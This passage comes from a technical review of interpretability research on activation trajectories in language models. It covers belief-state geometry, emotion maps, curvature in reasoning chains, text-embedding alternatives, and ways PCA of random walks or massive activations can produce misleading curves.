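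For a recurrent network, this argument is effectively a proof that the best possible predictor must keep the full belief. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implications are much less obvious for transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens, so they tested the claim by experiment.

### Belief-state geometry in small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained transformers with four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens on strings from HMMs. They ran every possible string through each trained network and recorded the activations at all positions. They then used linear regression to fit b ≈ Wa + c, which predicts the correct belief b from the activation a. Unlike PCA, this method uses a target supplied by theory.

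The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and the possible beliefs about which one it is in form a fractal inside the triangle. The regression found a plane in the final layer's activations where the points formed nearly the same fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. The pattern appeared gradually during training and held up when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the activations, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not a product of flexible fitting.

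The fractal can't show that the network represents more than the next token's probabilities. In Mess3, a linear formula converts beliefs into those probabilities and back, so a linear map can't distinguish the two.

The second process emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It is a better test because an observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about it, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between pairs of beliefs as read from the activations. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while distances between the next-digit probabilities accounted for only 31%. The network's activations therefore preserved differences between beliefs that did not affect its next prediction.

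However, this geometry appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers into one long vector. A trajectory recorded at one layer, as is usual, would have missed part of it.

These experiments tested for beliefs but not for the mechanism that updates them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention builds up the geometry by moving information within the space of beliefs. A transformer can predict well without representing beliefs linearly in its activations. Shai and colleagues cite one with hand-picked weights that solves the second task perfectly without doing so, which makes the linear form an empirical finding about trained networks.

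Natural language has far more hidden possibilities than the residual stream has dimensions, so a model could only hold beliefs about them in compressed form. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes one way to compress them. When several hidden processes shape the text at once, the network keeps a separate belief about each in its own set of directions, nearly perpendicular to the others. Ten independent processes with three states each have 59,049 joint states, but separate beliefs about them need only 20 dimensions.

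### From small networks to language models

The small transformers had trained on the processes they were tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 HMMs, most of them newly designed. These models had to infer each process from the sequence itself, and their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters.

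After that point, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the HMM. These figures overstate the case, because activations from much simpler sequences, in which each letter depended at most on the one before, also gave high values for three of the four families of HMM. The advantage of the real sequences over these controls is more informative, and its size correlated with the theory's predictions (r = 0.59 to 0.86). For two of the families, the activations also predicted beliefs better than the exact next-letter probabilities did.

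Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations at the last ten positions to encode a different belief. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the model's predictions shifted to those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not produce the intended predictions. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions. But next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the change may have worked through those probabilities alone. It is unresolved whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

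In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) describe a clear example of a belief changing from token to token. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of random whole numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the distribution. PCA of the activations at layer 14 showed one smooth curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 and another as the spread varied. In this task, where little else changed, the leading components did reflect the belief.

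In one test, the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The trajectory left the region for a mean of 300, passed through a region of high uncertainty and settled in the region for 700.

Steering the predicted mean from 300 to 500 by adding a fixed vector made the predictions far too spread out, because the straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve. Moving the activations along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value.

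*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A Gemma model generated the text, and at each token Jerpelea added one of eight vectors to the model's activations, which slightly changed its choice of words. The vectors were arranged in a ring. For the next token, the same vector stayed active with 95% probability, and otherwise one of its two neighbours replaced it. A small transformer trained only on this text had to infer the active vector from the words.

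A linear probe recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active vector 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer given the whole process. For a control network, trained on text in which the vector could switch to any of the other seven, the R² on the same documents was 0.41. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising each vector's effect on the words, and only a little from learning the order of the ring.

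The study also shows how a plot can mislead. The average activations for the eight vectors formed a ring in the correct order on the first two principal components. But just after a switch, the activations still carried traces of the previous vector, which was always a neighbour in that order, and this alone is enough to produce a ring. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the plot. A targeted search still found a ring in another plane, where the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. That plane accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages.

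### Stories in Space

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used the model's own answers as the standard, because nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for an ordinary story. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short synthetic stories and, after every sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly the story so far expressed each of six emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. In one story, a boy falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave and frees them. The happiness score drops when he falls, the sadness score rises when he finds the creatures, and both changes reverse by the end.

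In separate runs, the model read the stories without any questions, and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence. They used UMAP and PCA to make one low-dimensional map from the ratings and another from the activations. They fitted the maps to the sentences where each emotion was strongest, using up to 1,000 per emotion and no more than three from any one story. They then placed the other sentences on the maps and connected each story's sentences in order.

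Several tests support the link between the two maps:

- Linear probes at layer 9 predicted the ratings in new stories with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one point out of ten.
- The distances between the centres of the six emotions on one map closely matched those on the other (r = 0.92). The match was also strong for genres (r = 0.89) and weaker for an arbitrary set of concepts (r = 0.71).
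- The arrangement of the emotions resembled one based on human ratings of how pleasant and how energetic each emotion is (r = 0.93 for the map of the model's ratings).

Six concepts give only 15 pairs, so these correlations rest on few data points.

To test for a causal effect, Bigelow and colleagues added vectors for particular emotions to the activations while the model read. A vector taken from a probe had to be added at several layers, because later layers cancelled its effect when it was added at only one. A vector calculated as the difference between two groups of activations worked at a single layer. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The closer two emotions were on the map of ratings, the more steering towards one affected the other (r = 0.65). For the arbitrary concepts, the map did not predict these side effects.

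Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a plain-language account of the work, justifies trusting the ratings on the grounds that the probes predict them from activations recorded before any question about emotion. This shows that the information is already there when the model reads the story, but it is weaker evidence of a belief state in the sense of the coin example. An average rating of 5 could mean that the model is certain the story is somewhat sad, or that it is unsure whether the story is very sad or not sad at all, and only the full distribution distinguishes the two. There is also no correct update to compare with the model's, so the study can't test whether the ratings change as Bayes' rule requires.

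An appendix to the paper shows that, besides emotion, the activations encode how far the story has progressed, so some of the movement across the map would occur whatever happened in the plot. The flat map may also leave out more at sentence ends, where the paths are sampled, than elsewhere. In the Qwen model that He and colleagues studied, the local dimensionality of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby states differ, was highest at the last word of a sentence.

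### Straightening

An earlier idea about how trajectories might help prediction concerned their straightness rather than beliefs. Research on vision had suggested that the brain turns a sequence of images into a straighter path, so that it can predict the next state by continuing in the same direction. Hosseini and Fedorenko proposed that language models do the same with words. They reported that curvature dropped from the early to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, and that larger models straightened the paths more. A model trained on one million words barely differed from an untrained one. Straightening increased with 10 million words of training and again with 100 million, but a billion words brought no further gain. Sentences with straighter paths also tended to contain words that were less surprising.

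Hosseini and Fedorenko also tested text written by a model. They gave it the first three tokens of each of 5,815 human-written sentences and had it add seven more, always choosing the most probable token. The model's versions had straighter paths than the originals. They interpret this as a sign that the model favours straight paths when it predicts. But always choosing the most probable token produces unusually predictable text, and predictable text had straighter paths even when people wrote it, so the test doesn't show that straightness guides the choice of words.

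Later studies have narrowed the claim. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* reports that paths became straighter as Gemma-2-27B saw more of a continuous sequence, such as a walk around a grid of words. When the model learned from examples to name a country's capital, the paths through its answers did not become straighter. On riddles, they bent more after eight examples than after none. Straightening therefore seems to accompany predictable continuation, not problem-solving in general, and the study did not test whether it causes better prediction. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* finds that, at the layer most relevant to prediction, the direction of one step is almost unrelated to the direction of the next.

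Belief updating gives no reason to expect straight paths either. In the coin example, the probability of coin A is 0.80 after one heads. The next toss has a 0.68 probability of raising it to 0.94 and a 0.32 probability of lowering it to 0.50, so its expected value is still 0.80. This holds for any correctly updated belief about a fixed fact, because the belief should already include any change the reader could predict. If activations moved only as such beliefs changed, extending the last step would not predict the next state. The straightening and belief hypotheses are therefore separate explanations, and evidence for one does not support the other.

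### Logical form and curvature

In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the shape of a path reflects the logic of an argument regardless of its topic. They call these paths "flows" and propose that logic controls how they move. They used GPT-5 to create 30 logical templates of 8 to 16 steps and write them out for 20 topics, such as weather and sports, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They ran the resulting 2,430 arguments through Qwen and Llama models and averaged the final-layer activations of all the tokens in each step, which gave one point per step.

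They compared the paths by the positions of the points, by the direction of the moves between them (which they call velocity) and by how Menger curvature rose and fell along the path. The table gives the average similarity for Qwen3 0.6B between arguments that share a template, a topic or a language.

| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
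| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Position mostly reflected the language, while curvature was much more similar for arguments with the same logical template. The other five models gave similar results. When the researchers shuffled the steps, the similarities in position hardly changed, but those in velocity and curvature fell to 0.04 or less.

The result shows that curvature reflects something that stays the same when the topic and language change, but it is less clear that this is logic. Two arguments from the same template also share a sequence of sentence types, perhaps a conditional, then a fact, then a conclusion, and probably a similar pattern of long and short sentences. Shuffling the steps disrupts these patterns along with the logic. A stronger test would keep the logic and change the form of the sentences, or the reverse. Zhou and colleagues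 say that their work concerns understanding, not generation, and they do not relate curvature to whether a model reaches correct answers.

### Reasoning as a stochastic process

All these results come from text that the model only read, except for Hosseini and Fedorenko's seven-token continuations. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) studied chains of thought that the models wrote. All the studies follow or compare activations across the text rather than across layers, but they differ in what they count as one point.

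| Study | One point per | Layer | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai and colleagues | Token | Last, or all joined together | Read: strings from HMMs |
| Balcells and colleagues | Token | Each in turn | Read: letters from HMMs |
| Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues | Number | Mainly 14 | Read: random numbers |
| Jerpelea | Token | Each in turn | Read: text from a steered model |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Sentence | 9 | Read: synthetic stories |
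| Hosseini and Fedorenko | Token | Each in turn | Read: human sentences. Written: short continuations |
| Zhou and colleagues | Reasoning step | Last | Read: arguments by GPT-5 |
| Carson and Reisizadeh | Sentence | Last | Written: chains of thought |

Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 9,800 chains of thought from eight models, with about 40,000 moves from one sentence to the next. They treated each path as a stochastic process in which every move is a random disturbance plus a drift that depends on the current state. The first 40 principal components contained about half of the variance. In the recurrent networks that classified reviews, two or three components contained about 90%, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out far more of the variance for a chain of thought than for those networks.

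A single linear rule for predicting the next state from the current one reached an R² of about 0.51. Its errors fell into clusters, which suggested that the paths do not follow the same rule throughout. The researchers therefore allowed the process to switch among four "regimes", each with its own drift and its own amount of noise:

next state = current state + drift of the current regime + noise of the current regime

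This raised R² to about 0.68 on new chains. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes correspond to phases such as breaking a problem down, putting an answer together, exploring or getting stuck in a loop. They chose four regimes using a statistical criterion, but the phase names are their interpretation of the clusters.

The switching process resembles an HMM, but researchers use its hidden regimes to describe the activations, and the result could hold even if the language model doesn't represent them. The belief experiments instead test whether the model's activations track a hidden process that generates the text. The next state may be predictable simply because successive sentences in a chain of thought usually concern the same problem, which by itself would make their activations similar.

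## The case for studying the generated text instead

If successive activations in a chain of thought are similar mainly because successive sentences concern the same problem, researchers might learn just as much from the sentences. Text is also easier to obtain, because users of a closed model can save its output but not its activations. It is easier to interpret too, because anyone can read the sentence that a point on a plot stands for. To draw a trajectory from text, researchers still have to turn each piece of it into numbers, and the methods differ mainly in how they do this.

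### The animation of DeepSeek R1

In February 2025, an animation of the "thought process" of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that displays its chain of thought, reached the top of the programmers' forum Hacker News. Its creator copied chains of thought from DeepSeek's public chat page, for prompts such as "Describe how a bicycle works", cut them into pieces, converted each piece into a text embedding with an OpenAI model, and used t-SNE to plot the embeddings in two dimensions.

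The author also measured the size of each step by the cosine similarity between successive embeddings. This calculation uses the full embeddings, so the distortions of t-SNE don't affect it. Averaging over ten chains, the author saw a "search" phase with large steps, then a stable "thinking" phase, and finally a "concluding" phase.

These phases are one person's reading of a small sample. The author rescaled the step sizes to run from 0 to 1, so the chart shows which steps are relatively large but not whether any is large in absolute terms. A text that opens with varied remarks, works through the details and then sums up could produce the same curve, whatever the model computed while writing it.

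A more basic objection is that the embeddings come from another model and represent what a piece of text is about rather than what it concludes. "So the answer is B" and "So the answer can't be B" have the same subject and almost the same words, so an embedding model may place them close together even though their conclusions are opposite. A switch from prose to algebra may move the embedding a long way even when the reasoning hasn't changed.

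### Distance to each answer

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, get around this problem by using the probabilities of the model that wrote the text. (They are a different group from the one that compared logical templates.) Their method applies to multiple-choice questions. They divide a chain into "thoughts", usually sentences, and after each one they compute how probable the model would find each answer choice if it came next. The distance from the text so far, s, to a choice c that is |c| tokens long is

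d(s, c) = p(c | s)^(−1/|c|)

The exponent keeps long answers from seeming distant merely because they contain more tokens. Suppose three one-token choices have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their distances are the reciprocals, 2, 4 and 8, and dividing each by the total gives 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57. These three numbers give the text's current position, which changes with the next thought. "So the answer is B" and "So the answer can't be B" should now be far apart. t-SNE is needed only to plot the positions.

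The position resembles the belief in the coin example, except that it covers only the listed answers. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues describe it as "belief dynamics". Calculating it requires not only the text but also the probability the model assigns to any chosen continuation, which in practice means using an open-weight model.

The paper applies the method to Llama models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using 50 questions from each of four datasets and ten chains per question. Its main finding is that wrong chains settle on an answer earlier than correct ones. For the 70-billion-parameter model on algebra problems, the paper fits a trend to the distance between each position and the end of the chain. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, this distance shrank by about 2.5% per thought in wrong chains and grew by about 2.6% per thought in correct ones. Three other prompting methods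 showed the same contrast, though less strongly. The paper describes correct chains as converging late, but a growing distance means that the fitted trend shows no gradual approach to the answer.

The answer that was closest partway through a chain was often not the final one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two matched only 48% of the time. In chains of random thoughts, they matched 66% to 92% of the time, which suggests that the model's real reasoning changes which answer is closest.

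One chain shows how closely the distances can follow the words. The question was about an appliance priced at 60% above wholesale cost and then sold at a 20% discount, which makes the correct answer 28% above cost, choice B. The chain reached 28%, repeated it, and then ended with "The answer is C." The distance to B rose from 0.077 to 0.182, but a reader would notice the same mistake without computing anything. Such cases were rare, occurring in 9 of 500 chains.

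Some of the paper's other measures are weaker. "Speed" is directness measured on the t-SNE map, where distances are unreliable. "Uncertainty" is the entropy of the rescaled distances, not of the probabilities, so it can be higher when the model is more certain. With five one-token choices, a model that gives one choice a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.01 each scores about 1.40. A much less certain model, which gives four choices 0.2 each and the fifth 0.001, scores about 0.12.

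*Landscape of Thoughts* also tests whether the positions can predict correctness. A small classifier was trained on the positions and on how often the leading answer matched the final one. Using it to weight the votes of ten chains per question raised accuracy over a plain vote by 6 percentage points on StrategyQA, by 1 point or less on two other datasets and not at all on the fourth. With up to 50 chains, accuracy on StrategyQA exceeded 65%, against about 30% for a plain vote. But StrategyQA's questions are yes/no, so the plain vote did worse than guessing and is a poor baseline.

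The method also requires a lot of computation. A chain of 20 thoughts with five answer choices takes 100 passes through the model. For open-ended questions, researchers would first have to invent plausible wrong answers, because poor ones are easy for a model to rule out.

### Graphs of many chains

A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, and a single trajectory shows only one of them. Some researchers therefore sample many chains and combine them into a graph. In one project, they collected 1,000 chains for each of several puzzles, mostly from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They split the chains into short pieces and grouped pieces with the same meaning, such as "1+2=3" and "2+1=3", using sentence embeddings first and then a language model for borderline cases. Each group became a node, and each chain became a path from node to node. The graphs took up about one thirty-fifth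 as much space as the original chains.

An early version merged any two pieces whose embeddings were similar enough. This produced long series in which each piece resembled the next but the first had little in common with the last. Requiring each piece to resemble every member of its group solved the problem.

They then tested whether they could use the graph to predict how an unfinished chain would end. They took about 100 partial chains per puzzle, had the model continue each one 150 times and recorded how often it reached the correct answer. To predict this share, they looked up the 20 sampled chains whose paths through the graph best matched the partial chain's. Across six test puzzles, the graph-based predictions had the smallest average error, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's when it was given 20 sample chains. Matching chains by their text embeddings alone gave larger errors than predicting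 50% every time.

None of the methods predicted well, but the plain embeddings' failure supports the objection to the R1 animation, because closeness between embeddings revealed little about where a chain was heading.

### Text and weights fix the activations

The main argument for studying the text doesn't depend on how researchers represent it. A transformer's activations are a fixed function of its weights and the tokens it has read:

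activation of token t at a layer = f(tokens 1 to t, weights)

Chance may decide which token comes next, but once that token is part of the text, nothing random remains. Researchers already rely on this when they run a model over a finished text to recover its activations. For any property Y, such as whether the final answer is correct, it follows that

P(Y | text, weights, activations) = P(Y | text, weights)

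Anyone with the text and the model's weights can compute the activations. The activations therefore add no information, in the strict sense that having them too can't improve the best possible estimate of Y.

The argument holds only if the text is complete, including any instructions or reasoning that the provider hides from users, and nobody has changed the activations by steering. Rounding also adds numerical noise. In the 16-bit format that Jaca and colleagues used, numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so any finer detail is lost.

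In their main experiment, they made tiny changes to the token embeddings of a prompt, ran a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on both the original and the altered input, and always chose the most probable token. In about 90% of cases, the two runs produced identical words at first, though their activations differed slightly. Eventually the difference changed which token was most probable, and the runs quickly diverged.

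This doesn't refute the argument, because no text corresponds to the altered embeddings, but rounding errors can change the model's choice of token in the same way. In a further test, the model could attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. With windows of intermediate size, the identical new words soon filled the window, so the model could no longer attend to the altered prompt and the runs never separated.

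The usual reply is that information is useful only to someone who can extract it. Suppose a text states two facts, x and y, each coded as 1 or −1, and we want to know whether they agree, which is given by the product xy. The text determines xy, but if all four combinations are equally common, no linear function ax + by + c explains any of the variation in xy. If the model has already computed xy and stored it along some direction in its activations, a linear probe can read it.

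The methods also differ in how much compute they need. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B needs 4,096 multiplications per token, using activations that the model has already produced. Processing the text with a second model of that size takes roughly 16 billion operations per token. It is therefore more useful to compare particular methods, such as a probe and a language model that monitors the text, or a probe and a predictor that uses text embeddings.

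### What one token's activation contains

Most activation trajectories use one token's vector at a time, and there is evidence that this vector is a narrow sample of what the model has computed. One reason, given in *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is that training pulls the final-layer activation towards the next token's vector in the unembedding matrix and pushes it away from the vectors of all other tokens. The training objective doesn't directly require the activation to summarise the sentence. For example, the paper describes one sentence about a merger and another about an operation, both about to end in "done". Their final-layer activations just before that word may be close together, although the sentences mean different things.

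In one test, predicting the next token from final-layer activations was 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate than predicting it from an average of the value vectors that attention passes between tokens. For later tokens, the final-layer activations were much less useful, and the value vectors did better.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well different vectors summarize a text, using 14 standard tasks such as search and judging whether two sentences have similar meanings. The table gives the average scores.

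| Vector used as the summary | LLaMA-2 7B | Qwen-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token's final-layer activation | 33.05 | 23.93 |
| The same, after a prompt asking for the meaning in one word | 43.55 | 41.77 |
| Activations averaged over all tokens and several layers | 33.14 | 32.93 |
| Value vectors averaged over the same tokens and layers | 52.25 | 51.59 |

Prompting the model to give a sentence's meaning in one word makes the next token a summary of the sentence, and it also makes the last activation a much better summary. This is good evidence that the activation depends heavily on what the model is about to write. Using a single token explains only part of the gap between the first and last rows. Averaging activations gave no real gain for LLaMA-2 and a 9-point gain for Qwen-3, while switching from activations to value vectors added about 19 points for both.

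Two points in a plot of final-layer activations may be close because similar words come next, and a jump may mean only that the next word is different. This affects several studies described earlier, including those by Anderson and by Carson and Reisizadeh, which record only the final layer.

Distances between individual activations were also "often noisy and poorly correlated with semantic divergence" in Jaca and colleagues' experiments, though they give no figure for the noise. They therefore compared windows of 16 tokens, and also split the output into sentences and embedded each one with a separate model. The sentence paths of two runs separated gradually and the token paths in jumps, but the overall pattern was similar.

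The smoother curve isn't necessarily more accurate, because any vector that summarises many tokens will even out the differences between them. Sentence embeddings also can't show the small differences before the first changed word, since identical sentences have identical embeddings. Still, when a token-level path jumps suddenly, it is worth checking whether a sentence-level path shows a lasting change at the same place.

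The text can also explain shapes in the activations. Jaca and colleagues made plots that mark every pair of moments at which a path passes through nearly the same place. Some plots contained regular stripes or grids, and the corresponding outputs were lists of suggestions or other repeated formats. Without the text, a reader might take these patterns as a sign of a cycle in the computation.

### Averaging over the generated tokens

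Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) make the clearest comparison between one token and many in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, asked it to imagine each scene and recorded the final-layer activations of the first 128 tokens it wrote. A separate vision model represented the captioned images. The researchers then measured whether captions with similar activations belonged to similar images, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated data score about 0.

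Averaging all 128 activations gave a score of 0.41, while the best single position scored 0.29. Averaging over the prompt's tokens gave 0.18, no better than the best single prompt token. The benefit of averaging disappeared when the researchers paired captions with the wrong images, so averaging alone doesn't explain it. Combining the beginning, middle and end of an output also worked better than using any one of them, which suggests that different tokens carry different parts of the meaning.

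No single point on a token-by-token plot is the best available summary of the passage. But averaging the whole output leaves only one point, which can't show change over time. A running average keeps the order but artificially smooths the path, so researchers have to trade detail about meaning against detail about timing.

These averages are still activations, so the result doesn't show that text embeddings would do as well. Another experiment in the paper suggests that embeddings might miss something. The score at successive tokens rose and fell in a regular pattern as Qwen3 wrote a generic opening, repeated the prompt, recalled facts and described the scene. When another model, OLMo3-7B-Think, processed the same text, the pattern disappeared. The pattern therefore depended on the model as well as the words, unlike the phases in the R1 animation, which came from another model's embeddings.

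Wang and colleagues also inserted the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of Qwen3's direct answers. The score jumped immediately, before the answer mentioned anything in the scene. The activations could distinguish one scene from another because attention carried information into them from the caption, whereas an embedding of the phrase alone would be the same for every caption.

The meaning of the text transferred between models better than the timing did. OLMo3's averaged activations matched the images more closely when it read Qwen3's descriptions than when it read its own. One of OLMo3's descriptions incorrectly placed a Dublin power station in Ontario.

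## The case that the shapes come from the method

PCA can turn a trajectory into a smooth, orderly curve even if every step was random, whether the trajectory comes from activations or from text embeddings. Sceptics therefore doubt that we can learn much from a striking curve about what a model computed. They base their case on a mathematical result about random walks and on features of transformers that can dominate a plot.

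### PCA of a random walk

In a random walk, each state is the previous state plus an independent random step that averages zero:

x(t) = x(t−1) + random step

In thousands of dimensions, two random steps are almost perpendicular nearly every time, because the products of their coordinates are positive about as often as negative and largely cancel. If each step has a length of about 1, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two states s steps apart is about s. This distance varies little from one random walk to another, so all high-dimensional random walks with the same number of steps have nearly the same shape, apart from rotation.

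For example, a walk with that shape could go through the states (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), with each step in a new direction. The first PCA component explains 68% of the variance, the second 20% and the third 12%.

| State | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | 0.35 |
| 2 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Each step in this path was independent of the one before. On a plot, though, the path moves steadily from left to right while it dips and recovers, and a reader might mistake this for one process that builds up and another that comes and goes.

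Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, derive the result for a walk of any length n. They take the n × n matrix of dot products between the centred states. Its eigenvectors give the path's coordinates on each component, up to scale, and its eigenvalues give the variances. The inverse of this matrix is simple (strictly it is a pseudo-inverse, because centring removes one dimension). Multiplying a sequence u by it gives, at each point away from the ends,

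2u(t) − u(t−1) − u(t+1)

An eigenvector is a sequence for which this expression is a fixed multiple of u(t). Cosine waves have this property, and the conditions at the two ends of the walk allow only waves with a whole number of half-periods. The coordinate on component k is therefore proportional to

cos( πk(t − ½) / n )

and its variance is proportional to 1 / (2 − 2cos(πk/n)), which is close to n²/(π²k²) in a long walk. The variances of all the components add up to (n² − 1)/6, so component k explains a share of about

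6 / (π²k²)

In a principal component analysis of a long, high-dimensional random walk, the first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Twelve components explain 95%. So finding that three components explain 83% of the variance in a single long trajectory is not enough to show that the computation is simple.

Plotting one of these waves against another produces a Lissajous curve, the figure that two oscillations at right angles trace out. Component 1 completes half a period and component 2 a full one, so their plot is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Components 1 and 3 give an S-shaped curve. Components 2 and 3 give a curve that crosses itself, so the path seems to return to an earlier state, although a walk in so many dimensions practically never does.

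Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The predicted and simulated curves generally differed by less than the width of the plotted lines. The curves remained when the steps were larger in some directions than in others. When a steady drift is added, the first component follows it and the rest behave like those of an ordinary random walk.

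The smoothness depends on the number of dimensions. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows a five-dimensional walk that looks random on its first two components, while one in 500 dimensions forms a clean arch. The first component's share of the variance is less sensitive, averaging about 60% in Moore and Ahmed's simulations whatever the number of steps or dimensions. The method can therefore make the first component explain much of the variance even when a chain of thought has more tokens than its activations have dimensions.

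### Smooth and delayed signals

PCA can give similar components for random walks and for very different data. When the similarity between two states depends mainly on how far apart they are in time, and fades slowly as that gap grows, the leading components are close to slow waves. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that PCA produces such waves from smooth signals that do not oscillate, and from time-shifted copies of one signal. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) compares this to Fourier analysis, which also describes smooth signals mostly through their slowest waves.

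An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of time shifts. Suppose every neuron in a recording produces the same brief rise and fall, z(t), with its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. The response of neuron i is then approximately

aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the slope of z. Without the shifts, a single component would explain everything. With them, a second component appears that roughly follows the slope, first positive and then negative. Plotting it against the first gives a loop, although each neuron only rose and fell once. Something similar could happen in a language model if some coordinates of the activations responded to a change of topic a few tokens later than others.

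Researchers can also create the smoothness themselves by averaging over overlapping windows, or by embedding longer and longer prefixes of a text, because consecutive prefixes share nearly all their text.

### Fitting on one stretch and projecting another

As a control, Moore and Ahmed propose fitting the components on the first half of a sequence and projecting the second half onto them. In a random walk, the first component of the first half is the direction the walk happened to take. Later steps are no more likely to go that way than any other, so the component should no longer explain more variance than other directions.

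They tested this on simulated walks in 100 dimensions. When the steps were equally large in all directions, ordinary PCA still found most of the variance in one component. Most of that bias disappeared when they measured the variance on the second half of the walk. When they cut the second half into pieces of 25 steps, measured the variance within each piece and averaged the results, the bias shrank further and every component had roughly equal variance. The same procedure can also detect real low-dimensional structure. In another walk, where the steps were ten times larger in 14 of the dimensions, it correctly showed that about 14 components had much more variance than the rest.

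Moore and Ahmed wanted to understand how the influenza strain H3N2 evolves. Earlier researchers had drawn two-dimensional maps of its strains, using laboratory measurements of how well antibodies against one strain block another. These measurements cover only some pairs of viruses and antibody samples and don't give full coordinates, so Moore and Ahmed used a different test on the real data. In a high-dimensional walk, the average squared distance between two states grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. The flu data followed this pattern from year to year. They also compared the data with 10,000 simulated walks for each number of dimensions and found that a walk in fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely.

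They also found that holding out data at random can give false reassurance. They fitted maps to 90% of the distances between points on a simulated 100-dimensional walk and used them to predict the other 10%. Two-dimensional maps predicted these as well as maps with up to 20 dimensions. A point left out of the middle of a smooth path is easy to predict from the points around it, so for a trajectory the held-out data should be a later stretch or, better, different texts.

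### A few very large coordinates

In transformers, a few activation values can determine the first component. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a very few activation values can be as much as 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these values occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They stay nearly the same whatever the text, and attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens that have them. This helps explain why the first token has such a long activation vector in the models that Ning and colleagues plotted.

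One such value can account for most of the variance in a set of activations. For example, if 100 tokens have 4,096 coordinates each, every coordinate has a variance of 1, and one coordinate of one token is then changed to 1,000, that single number accounts for about 71% of the total variance. The first principal component then points almost exactly along that coordinate, and if the token is part of the trajectory, the path seems to make an enormous jump and then return.

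Centring removes a large value that is the same at every token, so this problem comes from large values that appear at only a few tokens. Trajectories that start at the end of the prompt usually exclude the first token, but they may still include the first full stop. Studies in which a model reads a text without a prompt include the first token.

The simplest remedy is to leave these tokens out of the PCA. Another is to leave out the affected coordinates, which a researcher can find from each component's weights. If one or two coordinates have nearly all the weight, the component shows little about the rest of the vector. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation also limits their influence, but it magnifies coordinates that hardly vary. *From Signals to Trajectories* (Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to trajectory analysis for brain recordings, recommends against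 scaling this way automatically, because differences in size may be meaningful.

The model depends on the values even when an analysis removes them. Setting them to zero during a run severely damages its performance, while replacing them with their averages does little harm, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). They matter as constants, so they are a poor guide to how the model's processing changes from token to token.

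### Position in the text

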